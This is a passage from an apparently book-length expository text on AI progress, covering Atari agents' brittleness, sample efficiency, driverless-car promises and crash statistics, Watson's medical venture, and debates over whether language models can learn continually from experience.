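In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), Blüml, Tatai and colleagues took programs trained on the full 200 million frames and measured their scores before and after changing the games. Most of the changes made the games easier; one stopped all the cars in a game about crossing a road. Even the most robust of the standard programs, IMPALA, lost more than half its score on 10 of 15 games. About 130 people also played, and on average they did better after the changes on 13 of the 15.

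In Pong, a simple form of table tennis, the researchers could identify a cause. The computer opponent always moves its paddle level with the ball, so a program can learn to watch the opponent instead of the ball. When they made the opponent stand still, the programs played worse. Such a shortcut earns full reward during training, so the reward does not reveal that the program is relying on a coincidence.

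The comparison somewhat favours people. They had just practised the original game, and they could keep learning during their 15 minutes with each changed version, whereas the networks were frozen. IMPALA also stayed above human level on average across a wider set of changed games. But a person in an unfamiliar kitchen can keep learning too, so the ability to do so is part of what the machines lacked.

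### How fast people learn the same games

For *Human Learning in Atari* (2017), Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues paid people online to play one of four Atari games that they had never played. The players were told only which keys to use. On three of the four games, they reached the professional tester's level within 15 minutes. On all four, they took only a few minutes to pass the score of an improved DQN with 115 hours of practice. The team deliberately included two games at which the network eventually did better than people, which it did after 920 hours. They also compared each person's best score so far with the tester's average, which makes the players look somewhat faster than they were.

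The team then varied what people knew about Frostbite before they started. Blurring the birds and fish into plain shapes made no significant difference to the average score in the first game (417 points, against 356 normally). Watching someone else play for a minute and a half raised the average to 1,144, and reading the instruction manual raised it to 1,848. Knowing the rules apparently helps much more than recognising the objects. Tsividis and colleagues think people learn quickly because they expect a world of objects with stable properties and soon build a model of how those objects interact. Their results fit this explanation but don't test it against many others.

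Lake and colleagues point out that a person can also change goals immediately. Someone who has learned Frostbite can aim for the lowest possible score, or try to beat a friend by only a little. DQN would need new rewards and a lot more training for each new goal.

One reviewer of Lake and colleagues' paper objected that comparing DQN with adults was unfair, because adults bring years of experience to a new game while DQN starts with nothing. Lake and colleagues accepted this and replied that it was their point, because people never start from scratch and machines would also have to learn to use earlier knowledge. DQN's 924 hours of play are therefore a poor measure of how much experience a machine needs. Most of those hours went on learning things a person already knew, such as how to see, and a machine might be able to learn those once and reuse them.

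In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) tried to build that kind of knowledge into a program. A review on the Alignment Forum, *Building AIs that learn and think like people*, objects that the researchers hard-coded much of this knowledge and tuned the program to games they had written themselves. If so, engineers had again supplied part of what the program was meant to learn.

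### EfficientZero and DreamerV3

By 2021 a program needed only about as much practice as the human tester. EfficientZero, by Ye and colleagues, played each of 26 Atari games for two hours, 1/500 as long as DQN. It beat the tester on 14 of the games. Its median score was 109% of the tester's, and its mean was 194% because a few very large scores pulled it up.

EfficientZero is a version of MuZero with three changes, which mostly extract more information from each frame:

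- MuZero's model learns from a few numbers per step, such as the reward. EfficientZero also compares its predicted hidden state with the one it computes from the next screen, which gives it hundreds of numbers to learn from.
- It predicts the total reward over the next few steps instead of the reward at each one. In Pong, it is easy to see that a player is about to lose the point and hard to say in exactly which frame.
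- Old recordings show what an earlier, worse policy earned, so EfficientZero uses its current model to revise those values.

| Program | Experience | Human comparison | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, per Atari game | 924 hours | About 2 hours' practice | About 460 |
| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million games | About 50,000 games in a lifetime | About 420 |
| OpenAI Five, Dota 2 | About 45,000 years | About 4 years in a ten-year career | Over 10,000 |
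| EfficientZero, per Atari game | 2 hours | About 2 hours' practice | About 1 |

EfficientZero achieved this without any experience of other games, so the huge amounts of play used in previous years were partly a result of wasteful methods. But the 26 games don't include Montezuma's Revenge, and each game still required its own network.

*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) reports that DreamerV3 beat specialised methods on more than 150 tasks, including Atari games and simulated robots, with one set of settings. Before this, moving a method from video games to robotics usually took experts weeks of adjustment. DreamerV3 learns a model of its environment and practises mostly inside that model, 16 imagined steps at a time, while a second network estimates the rewards beyond those steps. The preprint, *Mastering Diverse Domains through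 World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), also reports that larger networks needed less real experience to learn a task.

DreamerV3 was also the first program to collect a diamond in Minecraft without human recordings or a planned series of lessons. Minecraft creates a new landscape for each game, and an experienced player needs about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions to find a diamond. DreamerV3's $\gamma$ was 0.997, so a reward 24,000 steps away had practically no weight. It could learn because the researchers also chose earlier steps towards the diamond to reward, such as making a wooden pickaxe.

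### What this did to the argument of 2011

These results most weaken the claim that narrow successes depend on engineering for the particular task. DQN's designers built in almost nothing specific to Breakout, and AlphaGo Zero's designers gave it little information about Go beyond the rules. By 2020, a general method could produce a specialised program.

The claim that engineering doesn't carry over from one task to another is mostly true of the trained policies, but not of the learning methods. The methods carried over very well from Go to chess, and later from Atari to Minecraft. Most policies worked only on the game they were trained on, and some failed even on easier versions of it. Adding a second skill meant training a second network, which takes much less human work than rebuilding Watson but still leaves each program with one skill.

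The game results provide little evidence about whether a human-level machine must learn through interaction. They show that such learning developed faster than "decades away" implied, at least where programs could practise in a simulator and receive a score. AlphaZero's success at Go was better evidence of progress towards human-level AI than Watson's victory, because AlphaZero's method could be tried on other problems. How much better depends on how many human tasks come with a simulator and a score. Cooking in a borrowed kitchen has neither, and if engineers have to build them for each new task, much of the work becomes task-specific again.

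## What became of driving and quiz answering after 2012

Driving on real streets has no built-in simulator or score, and companies spent the years after 2012 trying to create both. Driving remained a specialised project and took far longer than the companies had predicted. By contrast, within ten years of Watson's victory, general-purpose language models were answering trivia questions, although nobody had designed them for quizzes.

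### Promised dates and actual ones

When California passed a law on driverless cars in September 2012, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use one within five years. Other companies soon announced dates too.

| Who, and when | Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, 2012 | Ordinary people can use driverless cars within five years | Google's project, by then called Waymo, opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020 |
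| Ford, August 2016 | Mass-produced cars without steering wheels in ride services by 2021 | Ford closed Argo AI, the company developing its driving software, in 2022 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, October 2016 | A car drives itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla did not make the trip in 2017 |
| General Motors, November 2017 | Driverless taxis in big cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022, and GM stopped funding the service in 2024 |
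| Waymo, March 2018 | Up to 20,000 new cars within about two years of production, enough for a million trips a day | More than 500,000 paid rides a week in 2026 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, April 2019 | Over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla began paid rides in Austin in June 2025 with a small fleet and an employee in each car |

Predicting an early date helps a company raise money and hire engineers, so this list is a poor guide to what driving researchers privately expected. It still includes the people with the most experience of the problem. Brin's date was only about three years too early, but the service that opened in 2020 covered a small, carefully mapped area with wide roads and little rain.

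Companies still make such promises. According to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026), the truck developer Aurora plans to add 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026 and to have 30,000 on American highways by 2030.

### The RAND calculation

Part of the delay came from situations so rare that engineers seldom met them in testing. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the software had detected her more than five seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her. Each change discarded the record of her earlier movement, which the software needed to predict her path. The investigators also found that the software's designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

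In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, explained why road tests alone could not show that self-driving cars were safe. In 2013 Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles, and 32,719 people died in crashes, or one death for about every 92 million miles. Somebody who drives 13,000 miles a year would need about 7,000 years to cover that distance.

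Suppose a driverless fleet has exactly this death rate, $r = 1.09 \times 10^{-8}$ per mile. Its chance of driving $m$ miles without a death is

$$(1-r)^m \approx e^{-rm}.$$

For 95% confidence that the true rate is below $r$, the test has to be long enough that a fleet with rate $r$ would get through it without a death only 5% of the time. So

$$e^{-rm} = 0.05, \qquad m = \frac{\ln 20}{r} \approx \frac{3.00}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}.$$

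A few days after the Tempe crash, Smith (2018) told a mailing list of safety engineers about RAND's result in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*. A hundred cars averaging 25 mph, day and night, would need about 12.5 years to cover the required distance. When RAND published the report, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles, less than half of one per cent of that distance, according to a RAND statement by Paddock quoted in Fortune (2016).

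A single death during the test raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Counting fatal crashes instead of deaths would lengthen the test by only about 9%, based on 35,091 deaths in 32,166 crashes. Driverless Future, a website about the industry, cites those figures and argues that RAND should have counted crashes because one crash can kill several people.

Showing that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers takes much longer. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) reports RAND's figure of 5 billion miles to show a 20% improvement. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 55 deaths, and a fleet that is 20% safer would cause about 44. A count that averages 44 typically varies by about 6.6 (the square root of 44) in either direction through chance alone. The difference of 11 deaths is about 1.65 times that variation, which is just enough for 95% confidence in a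 one-sided test.

The calculation also assumes that the fleet's death rate stays constant, but developers keep changing the software. And the human rate covers all roads, so 275 million miles in quiet suburbs would be weaker evidence than the formula implies. But injuries can be compared after far fewer miles. Americans reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles in 2013, about 70 times the number of deaths, so the same test for injuries needs only about 4 million miles. This is why the useful comparisons so far concern injuries and damage.

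### Driverless taxis in late 2026

By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, within 2% of RAND's distance, but the company says that is too few for a statistically significant result on deaths. RAND also required that there be no deaths over that distance, and there have been some. In January 2025, for example, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit vehicles waiting at a light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a man in another car. The Waymo didn't cause the crash, but the national death rate also includes people who die through somebody else's fault.

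Waymo gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 a week in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. The 2026 figure is about 71,000 a day, or 7% of the million a day Waymo had talked of in 2018. UA.News' *Waymo to expand US robotaxi areas by nearly 250 square miles* reports that in October 2026 the company said it operated in 15 American metropolitan areas. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, counts 13, perhaps because the two counts divide neighbouring areas differently. In California alone the cars completed 1,528,823 rides in September, but they drove nearly half their miles there without a passenger, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

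Waymo's software can request help from a person in an operations centre when it can't interpret a scene. The person might confirm that a lane is closed or suggest a way round an obstacle, but the car still steers itself. Waymo says the cars still count as autonomous, cites an outside audit that agrees, and says remote assistance helped it expand safely. In February 2026 it told a US senator that about 70 such people were on duty at any time for roughly 3,000 cars, or one for every 40 or so. The service therefore still relies on human judgement in some unusual situations, but needs far fewer people than cars.

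Cruise relied on people far more heavily. *The New York Times* reported in November 2023 that Cruise staff had to intervene every 2.5 to 5 miles. A month earlier, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran her over. The car then dragged her about 20 feet (*Waymo Spotlights Safety Record*) because its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and followed its procedure of pulling over. Pulling over is sensible after most side impacts, but nobody had planned for a person under the car. California suspended Cruise's permits, and the company never resumed its driverless service.

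Tesla, Amazon's Zoox and Motional are also expanding. Federal regulators opened an investigation a day after Tesla launched its Cybercab in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). None of these companies publishes the mileage needed to compare its crash rate with that of human drivers, as Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) also notes.

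### How the cars compare with human drivers

Counts of crashes are easy to misread. By 19 November 2026 Waymo vehicles had been in 536 of that year's 572 reported crashes of autonomous vehicles in California, according to Land Line, but Waymo also has by far the largest fleet there. A fair comparison needs miles driven and a common definition of a crash. The main peer-reviewed one, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), is by Waymo's own researchers and covers 56.7 million driverless miles. The method is roughly as follows:

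1. Count the Waymo vehicles in crashes of a given severity, using the reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, and divide by miles driven.
2. Compute the human rate from police reports and traffic volumes in the same counties, leaving out freeways.
3. Give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, since crash rates vary within a city.
4. For injury crashes, raise the human rate to allow for the 32% that people don't report to the police.

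The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes than the human rate implied.

Waymo regularly repeats the calculation with new data. Up to June 2026 it had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. The human rate includes an uncertain correction for unreported crashes. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction still 74%. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the reduction was 95%, or about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58.

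An independent study reached a similar conclusion. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), examined crashes from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, so the researchers read 736 reports and judged which crashes an ordinary person would have reported to the police (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Only 22% qualified, and 64 of these involved driverless Waymos, which had driven about 50 million miles.

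According to Smart Cities Dive, that is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% below the human rate of 4.06. Which crashes an ordinary person would report is partly a matter of opinion, but human drivers would have had about 203 over the same distance. The researchers would have had to wrongly leave out about 140 crashes for the difference to disappear.

The results varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin. The Austin figure means very little because it is based on about 555,000 miles, as Collision Repair Mag points out. At the overall human rate, that distance would produce about two crashes.

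Empty driverless cars complicate the comparison of injuries because they have nobody inside to hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the share of fairly severe crashes that injured someone. It was 66% for human-driven vehicles, 28% for all driverless ones, and 44% for driverless ones with a passenger. Empty cars therefore explain about 42% of the gap between human-driven and driverless vehicles. However, Jang had only 80 crashes of occupied cars, and trips with passengers may differ from trips without them in other ways. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which an airbag deployed were also 82% rarer.

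Jang also found that in severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle in front. This suggests that the cars are good at keeping their distance and stopping in time, although abrupt braking could also cause others to hit them more often.

The human rates include drivers who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone. They are the right baseline for estimating what would happen if Waymos replaced current traffic in these areas. But the comparison doesn't show that the cars drive better than a sober, attentive person, and there are no good figures for how many miles such people drive.

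### Construction zones and other failures

An average can also hide places where the risk is high, as the safety engineer Philip Koopman argues in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Both sets of crash comparisons leave out freeways, where Waymo's most serious recent trouble happened.

Waymo began driverless rides on Californian freeways in November 2025. It stopped them in May 2026 because cars had driven into construction sites, recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June, and returned to the freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. The next day, another car tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of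 Incidents* (2026). California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and the company then suspended freeway rides in other states too.

A construction zone is a clear case of distribution shift. The painted lanes and the stored map no longer match the open part of the road, and crews arrange the cones differently each time. A person who has driven past one site can usually manage the next. The Burlingame incident also shows a drawback of giving every car the same policy, since a situation that confuses one car may confuse all the others that meet it.

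The other failures of the period were mostly of this kind. In December 2025 Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles after some passed school buses that were flashing their red lights, and in May 2026 it paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Cars also shut down in San Francisco during a power outage. Engineers may not think to account for a flooded street until a car has driven into one, though any adult driver would know what to do about it.

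### From written rules to learned driving

In 2007, engineers wrote Boss's tactical rules by hand. Developers have since replaced more and more hand-written rules with neural networks, first for recognising objects and later for choosing actions. The obvious way to train a network to drive is to have it copy good human drivers. Mayank Bansal, Alex Krizhevsky and Abhijit Ogale tried this at Waymo in *ChauffeurNet* (2018), using 30 million examples from about 60 days of driving. Other software turned the sensor readings into a simple overhead picture of the road, and from this the network predicted where a human driver would go next.

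When trained only to copy, the network often hit a parked car or got stuck behind it in simulated tests, much as Ross and Bagnell's analysis of imitation predicts. To supply examples of recovery, the team shifted the car sideways in some of the recordings and drew a smooth path back to the original route. It also added simulated collisions and penalised the network for them. With these changes the network could get round the parked car and handle other situations in which copying alone had failed.

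Waymo researchers later added reinforcement learning. In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Yiren Lu, Justin Fu and colleagues trained a policy on more than 100,000 miles of recorded driving and let it practise in simulation, with penalties for colliding or leaving the road. In the most dangerous test situations, it had over a third fewer failures than a policy that only imitated the recordings.

A program can also learn to drive in a simulator without recordings of people. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Marco Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple used self-play, the method that had worked in Go, and let copies of one policy drive among each other for 1.6 billion simulated kilometres. The policy learned to merge, yield and get through traffic jams, and it beat specialised programs on several driving benchmarks that it had not trained on. But the simulator supplied the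 positions of the surrounding vehicles, whereas a real car has to work them out from its sensors.

Waymo now also uses large models to generate simulated scenes. The world model it announced in February 2026 produces camera images and laser readings for situations its cars have rarely or never met, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. These scenes can provide practice with rare events, but engineers or the model must still specify each event, and the simulation must be realistic enough to be useful. Tesla went further in replacing written rules. In 2024 it began giving customers software in which a neural network trained on human driving converts camera images into steering and braking commands.

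Unlike the cook in the unfamiliar kitchen, the cars do not learn during use. Waymo says it tests each new version of its software against fixed criteria before releasing it to the fleet. A car that meets a strange arrangement of cones can record it, but its policy stays the same until engineers have trained, tested and released another version. This is safer, because a car that changed its own policy overnight would be driving with one that nobody had tested. But it means that the cars still need people in order to improve, as Stanley did, and the process can be slow. With the freeway rides, Waymo found a problem in May, believed it had dealt with it by July, and met it again in November.

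### Watson in medicine

IBM's next big test for Watson was suggesting cancer treatments. In 2012 the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston began working with IBM on a program to do this, starting with leukaemia. Medicine looked similar to *Jeopardy!* because doctors' notes and medical journals are text.

By 2016 the project had cost MD Anderson about $62 million, according to an audit by the University of Texas System, and doctors were not using the program to treat patients. The program also didn't work with the hospital's new electronic records system. The auditors examined contracts and payments and said they were not judging the program's scientific merit, so the audit is better evidence of a badly run project than of a limit to the technology.

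The work was also difficult for technical reasons. A *Jeopardy!* clue has one agreed answer, and IBM had many thousands of old clues to train on. A patient's record is full of abbreviations and events whose order matters, the best treatment may be unknown, and its result may take years to appear. IBM sold another product, Watson for Oncology, that learned from specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York. In 2018 the medical news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. According to the documents, the program was trained on small numbers of invented cases, which can only teach a program what the specialists who wrote them already think.

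In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell the data and software of its Watson Health division to the investment firm Francisco Partners. Most of this had come from companies IBM had bought, so the sale ended a business strategy more than it ended the quiz program.

### Trivia without a trivia program

By then a very different kind of program could answer trivia. A language model learns by predicting missing or upcoming words in a large body of text. It can reliably predict the name in "Ford pardoned ___ in 1974" only if it stores something equivalent to the fact. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* (2020), by Adam Roberts, Colin Raffel and Noam Shazeer, measured how much a model stores this way.

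Researchers used T5, a Google model with up to 11 billion parameters, which had learned by filling in gaps in web text. They gave it extra practice at filling in names and dates, then trained it on questions paired with answers. It got about 60% right on TriviaQA, a collection of questions by trivia enthusiasts. It received only the question and couldn't look anything up, whereas Watson had depended on searching a stored library.

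Roberts and his colleagues still trained their model to answer questions, but OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, had no such training. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Tom Brown and colleagues reported that GPT-3 got 64% of TriviaQA right when given only the question, and 71% when its input also included 64 example questions with answers. The best system in their comparison that was trained for the task and could look up documents scored 68%.

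These scores don't show that GPT-3 would have beaten Watson at *Jeopardy!* in 2020. Watson got about 85% right when it attempted 70% of the clues, but it could choose which to skip. TriviaQA's questions are also more direct, and some may have been in GPT-3's training text. Task-specific engineering is easier to compare. About 20 people worked for years on a program for *Jeopardy!*, whereas trivia was one of dozens of tests that GPT-3's makers ran after training it.

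Ordinary trivia is now too easy to be a useful test of newer models. Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released in January 2025, has 2,500 questions at the level of academic specialists, from classical languages to mathematics. The best models scored under 10% at first, partly because the organisers had kept only questions that leading models of the time got wrong. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview scored 64.7% with tools such as web search and 56.8% without. Companies have released stronger models since, so these figures are best treated as a minimum for late 2026.

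FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that published evidence contradicts the official answers to about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. The first models to take the exam tended to give wrong answers with high confidence, whereas Watson had put question marks after its wrong answer "Toronto" to show low confidence.

### The cost of a mistake

Jennings got 92% of his answers right, and a program that gets nine clues in ten right is a champion. Driving requires far greater reliability. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or about one every 265,000 miles. At 25 mph, that distance takes about 10,600 hours, or some 38 million decisions if a driver makes one per second. Most bad decisions don't cause a crash, so people need not be right quite that often, but a program can be right 99.9% of the time and still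 be useless as a driver.

Driving is also more open-ended than a quiz. *Jeopardy!* clues cover almost any subject, but each one is a sentence that calls for a short answer. A car's task is always to get somewhere safely, but no one can list everything it may meet on the road. The driving projects show that a system can be narrow, in the sense of doing only one task, and still have to handle a great deal of the world's variety. Watson was suited to working with medical text, but not to a field where answers are uncertain and errors can do serious harm.

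Technical difficulty explains only part of the difference. Driving companies also had to buy cars, bring down the price of sensors and get permits, while a language model can reach millions of users through a website. Language models could also learn from an enormous supply of existing text, but there was no comparable record of what drivers see and do.

This history weakens the idea that narrow programs come first and general ones much later. Someone in 2011 who ranked tasks by narrowness would have expected driverless taxis well before a program that could answer questions on almost anything without special training. But OpenAI published the GPT-3 results in May 2020, five months before Waymo opened its driverless service to the public. The history also counts against the claim that a machine must act in the world to become good at answering a wide range of questions, because GPT-3 learned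 from a fixed collection of text.

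## General models trained on text, and whether they can learn on the job

The 2011 comparison was between programs that engineers built for one task and machines that learned by acting in the world. GPT-3, which gained broad knowledge from text, was neither. Later models kept that breadth and added some learning by trial and error. Researchers disagree about whether this combination can produce a machine that keeps learning on the job, as people do.

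### Prediction, then practice

Researchers call the first stage of training pretraining. Software splits a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average surprise,

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log_2 p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}).$$

Suppose a cooking forum contains the sentence "Half the pans won't heat because the hob is induction." If the model gives "induction" a probability of 1/4, that token adds 2 bits to the total loss, compared with 1 bit at a probability of 1/2. To do well on millions of such sentences, the model has to learn much of what a cook already knows when entering an unfamiliar kitchen. DQN lacked this kind of background knowledge when it started learning Breakout.

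Pretraining uses far more text than any person could read. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 250,000 years to read them. But the company only has to pretrain the model once, and every later task can draw on the result.

Goertzel argued in 2023 that general models trained on text were still narrow, although their scope was broader than any one person's. He called them "closed-scope" because he thought they could handle only the kinds of task that have examples on the internet. He pointed out that people keep inventing tasks that nobody could do a century earlier.

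The second stage is reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek described a version called R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to this stage without studying any worked solutions:

1. The model writes a group of solutions to one problem, say 16.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the model's code against tests, and awards 1 or 0. A second reward, with the same weight, covers correct layout.
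3. The training software subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation.
4. It then makes the tokens in above-average solutions more likely and those in below-average solutions less likely.

Suppose all 16 solutions have the correct layout and 4 are right. The layout reward is then the same for every solution and can be left out. The remaining rewards have an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43, so each right solution gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. With this training, R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition for American school students rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its solutions grew longer, and it began to recheck its steps.

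If all 16 solutions are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing, as DQN learned nothing from Montezuma's Revenge. Pretraining makes this much less common. The chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is about 93% for a problem that the model solves 15.6% of the time, but 0.16% for one that it solves once in 10,000 attempts.

So the second stage may mostly make existing abilities more reliable. Yang Yue and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). Models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt per problem, but with enough attempts the original models caught up and often solved more. But *ProRL* (2025), by Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia, reports that after longer training on more varied tasks, a model solved some tasks that the original model never solved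 in any number of attempts. The length of training therefore seems to matter.

The supply of suitable tasks also limits this stage. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests machine reasoning, argues that current models can automate a field only if they already have enough knowledge of it and the field provides an exact check of correctness. Programming and mathematics meet both conditions. Companies have since extended the method to longer tasks in which a model edits files, runs programs and reads the output before a checker judges the result. This is much closer to learning by acting, but the training normally ends before customers get the model.

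During use, a model can still adapt through in-context learning. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), Shivam Garg and colleagues trained small models on many invented linear formulas, then gave them examples from new ones. The models predicted new values about as well as the standard statistical method for fitting a line. They had learned something new, but only temporarily.

Gato, which DeepMind described in *A Generalist Agent* (2022), was an early attempt at one model for many environments. A single network with 1.2 billion parameters played Atari games, captioned pictures, chatted and stacked blocks with a robot arm. It reached at least half the expert score on more than 450 of 604 tasks. Unlike DQN, it didn't need a separate network for each game, but it learned by imitating recordings, most of them from specialised programs that had done the exploring. Its earlier training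 also didn't always help with new tasks, and brought no benefit when the team trained the model on an additional Atari game, Boxing. Text models have since taken on similar tasks, and Anthropic says its Claude Fable 5.2 can control robots on tasks it was never explicitly trained for, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

### The dispute over experience

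In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, argue that imitating people will bring AI less and less progress. They say that AI companies have used up most of the high-quality human text, and that people can't supply knowledge nobody has yet discovered. They suggest that a model trained on human reasoning from 300 years ago would have explained physics in Newton's terms. To do better, it would have to make predictions, carry out experiments and learn from the results.

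Their future learners would learn continuously from long streams of experience instead of starting afresh with each conversation. Rewards would come from the consequences of the learners' actions, rather than from a person's opinion of whether an action looks sensible. A health assistant, for example, might learn from its user's heart rate, sleep and activity over months.

Silver and Sutton's argument is least convincing on where the rewards come from. A program could easily be rewarded for raising a user's step count, but a user who is ill may need to rest. Silver and Sutton would let users give feedback on which measurements matter, which helps but brings back human judgement. They also acknowledge that experience in the physical world takes time to collect. Their own example of progress, DeepMind's theorem prover AlphaProof, began with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100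 million more. This supports adding experience to human knowledge, which few people who work on language models would oppose.

Sutton went further in an interview that September with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said a language model learns what a person would say, not what would happen. He argued that predicting the next word isn't a real goal, because the prediction doesn't change the world and isn't corrected by what happens there. He also doubted that imitation matters much in nature, where animals learn by trying things.

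Patel replied that pretraining could be the starting point for learning from experience, and that models already had a goal and a source of correction when they practised mathematics. He also pointed out that people learn complicated skills, such as hunting seals in the Arctic, largely from their culture. Sutton regarded such learning as a thin layer on top of trial and error. The historical evidence doesn't settle which kind of learning engineers must build first, since trial and error evolved before cultural learning, but R1-Zero got useful results from trial and error after pretraining on human text.

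Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led the AI team for Tesla's driving software, gave Patel a different diagnosis in October 2025. He accepts pretraining as a practical substitute for evolution, but considers today's reinforcement learning crude. A model may write 10,000 tokens and receive only one right-or-wrong verdict at the end, which carries at most one bit of information. Karpathy called this "sucking supervision through a straw". If the answer is right, training reinforces every token, including those in mistakes that didn't prevent the model from reaching it.

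R1-Zero's results show that a model can improve a lot from a little information if it has already learned a great deal. Karpathy agrees that the method works better than what came before it, but his larger complaint is that models lack several parts of a working mind, including continual learning.

In the same interview, Patel illustrated the gap with figures for Meta's Llama 3, and Karpathy agreed with the comparison. The 70-billion-parameter version was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so it can store roughly 0.07 bits per training token. While processing text, it keeps about 320 kilobytes of working information for each token in its input, some 35 million times as much. It is therefore not surprising that models use a document in their input far better than one in their training data. But at 320 kilobytes per token, a million tokens would take up 320 gigabytes, over twice the space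 of the model.

A million tokens is also not much experience. An employee who reads, hears and writes 50,000 words in a working day would get through a million tokens in about 15 days.

In the essay *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner* (June 2025), Patel gave the lack of continual learning as his main reason for doubting that human-level AI was very near. He had tried to use models for routine work on his podcast and found them passable from the start but unable to improve. An employee is useful after six months mostly because she has learned the context, noticed her own failures and found small ways to work better. He compared using a language model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving written notes to the next, which would fail however good the notes were.

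One reply is that much office work is more like following good notes than playing the saxophone. A programmer can keep a file of project instructions for a model to read at the start of each session. Patel accepts that this helps with software, but expects it to work less well where important knowledge is hard to put into words.

A company can also collect the experience of every copy of its model and use it to train the next version, as Waymo does with its cars. A model that learns more slowly than an employee could make up for it by learning from far more experience than one person can have. But until the next version is trained, a copy that makes a mistake for a customer in the morning will make it again in the afternoon, and many customers don't want their private work in a supplier's training data.

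Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, rejects the starting point as well. Goertzel quotes him as saying in 2023 that on the road to AGI, "Large Language Models are an off-ramp." One of his arguments is that a child takes in far more than text. By the age of four she has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If her eyes send her brain 2 megabytes a second, she has received about $10^{14}$ bytes, as much as the text used to train the largest models. Another is that errors accumulate. If each token has an independent chance $\epsilon$ of taking the answer off course for good, an answer of $n$ tokens stays on course with probability $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $n = 5{,}000$, that is less than 1%.

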